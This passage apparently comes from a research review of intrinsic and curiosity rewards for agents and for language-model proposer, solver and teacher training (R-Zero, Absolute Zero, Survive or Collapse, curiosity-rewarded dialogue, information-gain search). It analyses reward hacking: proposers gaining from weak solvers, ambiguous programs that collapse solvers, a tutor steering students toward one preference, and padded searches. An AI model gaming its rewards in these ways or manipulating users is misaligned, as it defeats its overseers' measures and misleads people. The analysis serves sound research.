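The researchers tested these rewards on three experimental design problems. In the first, the agent had to learn an unknown function over a square by measuring it at points it chose. The square was divided like a checkerboard, and measurements were noisier on some tiles. The researchers scored each policy by how well an exact learner could predict other points from the data the policy had collected. As the policy trained on surprisal earned more reward, its score fell, eventually below that of a random policy. Policies trained on learning progress or on the new reward did as well as one trained directly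 on the score.

The other problems were Mastermind, in which the player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs, and Alchemy, in which the agent learns how potions change stones. Surprisal worked well in both as long as the results were reliable. When one colour or one type of stone gave random results, the surprisal policy did worse than choosing at random in both games. The other two rewards remained effective, and the new one did best in the noisy version of Alchemy.

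These experiments are good evidence that rewards based on improvement can avoid noise. They do not test whether a policy would damage its predictor, because the predictor's weights were frozen and no data could overwrite them. Freezing the weights protects against that kind of forgetting, but it limits the predictor to the kinds of environment it was trained on beforehand.

A policy could still exploit a frozen predictor's weaknesses. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a policy trained for reward may reach situations that random actions rarely produced, where the predictor is unreliable. A surprisal reward includes all of the resulting error. A reward that compares two predictions is safer because it cancels any error they share, though an error in only one of them remains.

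The model's input also has a fixed maximum length. In a longer episode, old observations would have to drop out, and an agent could earn reward for lever A again once its earlier pulls of A were gone. This would have the same effect as a small replay memory, even though the weights would be intact. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that longer use may require occasional weight updates, and that training the predictor together with the policy would keep the predictor accurate on the data the policy collects. Either change would again let the policy's choice of data affect the predictor's weights.

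## Language models that choose data for a learner and are paid by its errors or gains

Several recent methods for training language models divide the work much as a curious agent does. One model, which corresponds to the agent's policy, writes or chooses questions for a learner, which corresponds to the agent's predictor. The first model's reward depends on how badly the learner answers, how unsure the learner is or how much it improves.

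A language model that chooses data for a learner could gain from a poor learner if the model's reward stays high while the learner is weak and the model's choices affect what the learner trains on. The gain is limited if the rewards telescope, meaning that they add up to the learner's overall improvement, as with rewards for learning progress on a fixed test.

### Questions that a solver finds hard

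*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each of them ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. An even split between two answers earns 1, seven matching answers earn 0.6, and ten earn nothing. The formula measures agreement instead of accuracy because nobody has supplied the correct answers.

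Huang and colleagues train the proposer for five steps while the solver's weights stay fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those for which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common one. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, treating its own most common answer as correct, and the cycle repeats. After three rounds, the average score of a model with four billion parameters on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1. It reached 45.0 with questions from an untrained proposer.

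The proposer's reward stays high as long as the solver's answers stay divided, and the proposer writes all the solver's training questions. The rewards don't telescope, because each one measures how divided the answers are rather than how much that division has changed. A question with two equally good answers would earn about 0.75 on average if the solver chose between them at random. But the solver trains to match its own majority, so it may settle on one answer, and the reward would then disappear even though the solver had learned nothing.

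In R-Zero, the proposer has an incentive to keep the solver weak, but training does not reinforce it. The proposer gets the whole reward for a question before the solver trains on it, so the question gets no credit for confusion it causes in a later round.

The solver also improved on a fixed set of questions. Its score on 200 first-round questions, graded against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 48% before training to 61% after three rounds. The solver saved after the first round scored 59% on first-round questions but 47% on third-round ones. Over these rounds, the proposer made the questions harder without making the solver worse.

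Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use programming tasks, for which a computer can check the answers. In most of them, the solver sees a short program and has to work out its output from its input or the reverse. In the rest, it has to write a program that fits a set of examples. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

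Zhao and colleagues' "learnability reward" gives the proposer 0.9 for a task that the solver gets right one time in ten and 0.5 for one that it gets right half the time, although they write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. Despite its name, the reward doesn't measure learning. If the solver's success rate on one kind of task stayed at one in ten, the proposer would receive a total of 18 for 20 such tasks. It would receive nothing if it were rewarded for increases in the success rate instead.

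*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, similarly objects that uncertainty measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a question would improve its ability to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for disagreement among several solvers, though an ambiguous question could still make them disagree.

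### One network in both roles

Absolute Zero uses a single network as both proposer and solver. An update that changes how the network writes tasks can therefore also change how it solves them, even before it trains on any of the new tasks. The network also earns both rewards. For a task with a success rate s between 0 and 1, the objective adds up to

(1 − s) + λs

where λ is the weight on the solver's reward. At λ = 1 the total is 1 whatever the success rate. With a smaller λ, the network would score higher by solving such tasks less often, and with a larger λ by solving them more often.

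Training credits the two rewards in this sum separately, the proposer's to the text of the proposal and the solver's to the text of the answer, so it never reinforces a wrong answer for raising the proposer's reward. An outer loop that selected whole networks by their total reward would not separate the two rewards.

The method raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. It raised a general model of the same size from 39.8 to 46.8, but that model reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role. Rewarding the proposer therefore added only 1.4 of the seven points. The researchers suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other when one network is trained for both.

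Huang and colleagues tested a single-network version of R-Zero. The table gives the average mathematics score after each round and the share of the solver's majority answers that were correct.

| Round | Score, two networks | Correct majority answers | Score, one network | Correct majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
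| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The single network did best after the first round and then declined. Huang and colleagues suspect that a network becomes overconfident when it answers its own questions. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from interference between the roles, which would also produce a decline.

### Stalls and collapses

R-Zero uses two networks, but its solver still eventually got worse at every size tested. The smallest solver, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the four-billion-parameter solver improved for three rounds and then got much worse.

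Wrong training answers may contribute to the decline, because the solver's majority answers become less reliable as the questions get harder. But Huang and colleagues found no common level of accuracy at which the decline began. The smallest solver began to decline when about 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the four-billion-parameter solver was still improving at 49%. The researchers suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce a model's variety and amplify its biases.

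According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the proposer converges early in training on a few question templates that satisfy the reward, at about the time the solver stops improving. The paper also notes that no outside check confirms that a question is difficult, so the proposer can earn its reward without learning what makes a question hard. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes collapse to a "Diversity Illusion" and measures variety by the skills that questions require.

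Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied collapse in more controlled experiments. One network proposed Python programs and predicted their output. As proposer, it earned 1 minus its success rate as solver, so a task it never solved earned the full reward of 1. The solver's reward depended on the true output in some runs, and only on how many of its 16 answers agreed in others. A filter, which the researchers could turn off, admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

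With the filter on, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, whichever reward it received. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs. The proposer had started writing programs whose output depended on random internal settings, on how the computer displayed decimal numbers or on side effects. The solver could learn little from such programs, even with a correct grading rule.

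This resembles the noisy television problem, except that the solver also trains on the noise and loses earlier skills. The proposer's reward approaches its maximum as the solver's accuracy approaches zero, which would also happen if the proposer were sabotaging the solver. But the proposer is rewarded immediately for a program with unpredictable output, so it could learn to write such programs without being rewarded for the later damage.

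A second set of runs supports this simpler explanation. Pu and colleagues replaced Python with a small language of 15 operators, in which every program gives a definite whole number. The proposer had the same reward and influence over the training data. Without the filter, solvers graded on the true output ended at 50% and 58%, close to their starting accuracy of 53%. If the proposer had learned to damage the solver by some other means, accuracy should have fallen here too, so the collapse in Python apparently needed ambiguous programs.

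When the solver's reward depended only on agreement, it collapsed in both languages, to 38% and 18% in the simpler one. Pu and colleagues explain that the easiest way for the solver to get this reward is to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. In Python, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output instead of the output the proposer claimed. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which let the solver reach agreement more quickly.

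When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap in training between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test programs did not drop much until the filter let through a far larger share, so the test score alone would not have revealed the problem early.

### Teachers that earn reward for improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, reward a teacher for what a student learns:

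r = student's accuracy after training − student's accuracy before training

The program measures both accuracies on the same 64 real mathematics problems, drawn from a pool that the original model failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The teacher never sees these problems. It writes sets of 64 practice problems with answers, and a copy of the student trains on each set for ten steps.

Sundaram and colleagues rewarded a teacher model for writing problems that measurably improved a student model. These problems quadrupled the student's single-attempt success rate on hard problems from the MATH benchmark and doubled it on HARP. The researchers report that this reward worked better than the intrinsic rewards common in self-play and avoided their instability and loss of variety. Many of the teacher's answers were wrong, but a problem's structure mattered more for the student's progress than a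 correct answer.

The student normally returns to its earlier weights after each round. If a set of problems makes the student worse, the teacher gets a negative reward and the program discards the damaged copy. The teacher therefore can't damage the student in one round and earn a reward for repairing it in the next, as the agent does with levers C and A.

The rewards still don't telescope across rounds, because a student that returns to its old weights can make the same improvement again. The program adopts an improved student as the new starting point only when the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01. A teacher that raised accuracy by 0.009 each round would stay below that threshold and collect 1.8 over 200 rounds, although one student's accuracy can't rise by more than 1. A teacher that planned across rounds might therefore gain by keeping its improvements small. Sundaram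 and colleagues' training doesn't expose the teacher to that incentive, because it credits each set of problems only with its own result.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor to improve the performance of a frozen student model. Whether the tutor's reward favours teaching the student or telling it the answer depends on which test the researchers use to measure learning. The tutor can't change the student's weights, so it can't cause the kind of forgetting that lever C causes. But the paper warns that a tutor trained with one frozen student may adapt to that student's particular mistakes.

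### Curiosity about the person in a conversation

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reward a teaching model for finding out how its student likes to learn. Another language model plays a student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a classifier estimates the probability of each preference from the conversation. The classifier's weights never change, so the teaching model can't affect its training.

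If pₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true preference after turn t, one version of the reward is

r = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

The total of these rewards depends only on the classifier's first and last probabilities, not on the length of the conversation. If the classifier starts at 0.5 and ends certain of the right answer, the total is 0.5. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the level of the probability, pₜ₊₁ − ½, at every turn. Under that reward, each turn after the classifier becomes certain adds another 0.5. Agents trained on the level learned to prolong their conversations, while those trained on the rise in the logarithm of the probability did not.

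Wan and colleagues cite the theorem that a telescoping reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In a conversation that ends, the theorem holds only if the program also subtracts the final value. Their formulas don't include that step, so an agent that draws out the student's preference finishes with a larger total reward. The bonus can therefore change which policy is best, which may be partly why it worked.

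The table shows how often each agent beat one trained without the curiosity reward. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the conversations and judged them separately on adaptation to the student's preference and on general quality.

| Reward at each turn | Adapting to students who prefer stories | Adapting to students who prefer activities | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the true preference's probability | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
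| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Level of that probability | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Change in the classifier's beliefs | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Classifier's certainty | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

The reward for certainty doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right. The agent trained on this reward adapted very well to students who preferred activities but almost never adapted to those who preferred stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories and games. The agent replied that it preferred hands-on learning too and proposed experiments, and the student then agreed that doing things was the best way to learn.

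Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the agent tries to make the classifier assign every student to one type. They also blame the main reward, which ignored students' preferences and led to similar behaviour in the agent without a curiosity reward. The judge still gave the steering agent the highest marks for general quality, so checking quality alone would not have revealed the problem.

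A telescoping reward for certainty would limit how much the agent could gain by prolonging the conversation, but it would not prevent steering. The rewards would add up to the overall rise in certainty, which the agent could still increase by making the student predictable. Rewarding the rise in the probability of the student's true preference avoids this because the researchers know the preference they gave each simulated student. With real users, someone would have to find out the true preference by other means.

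In these experiments, the agent changed the behaviour that its predictor had to interpret, so that the evidence pointed to the wrong answer. It did not make the predictor itself worse.

### Information gain in web search

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, train a language model to answer questions by searching the web over several turns. After each search, the program calculates how probable the model now finds the known correct answer. The reward is

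r = log p(answer, after this turn) − log p(answer, before this turn)

averaged over the words and word fragments of the answer. The model also gets a reward for its final answer. The same network chooses the searches and supplies the probabilities, but its weights stay fixed during a search. It learns from the retrieved text in its input, as Elmoznino and colleagues' frozen predictor does.

Wang and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so these rewards telescope, and their sum depends only on where the model starts and ends. A model that knows less at the start has more to gain, but all 16 attempts at a question start from the same weights. Training compares those attempts with one another, so it doesn't directly favour knowing less at the start.

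The program then normalises each reward by subtracting the average for that group of attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the total reward depend on the number of turns. Suppose the average gain is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A search that changes nothing then gets −0.4, which discourages wasted turns. If searches on a hard question instead lower the probability by 0.2 on average, the same useless search gets +0.4, so adding useless searches can raise the total.

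Wang and colleagues' method averaged 60.2 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 51.9 for the same seven-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its final answers. With the information-gain reward alone, the score was 53.5. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't exploit the reward. The scores show that higher rewards went with better answers, but not whether the model padded its searches on hard questions.

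The method did worse than training on final answers alone in about 3.6% of test cases, and Wang and colleagues trace most of these to ambiguous training questions. One question asked who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. The model's search found Nathalie Sarraute, a correct answer but not the listed one, and the model received a reward of −0.81.

*InfoPO* extends the idea to requests that leave out necessary details. It rewards a turn when the user's reply measurably changes what the agent does next. A misleading reply can change the agent's next action as much as a helpful one, so a rewarded change is not always an improvement.
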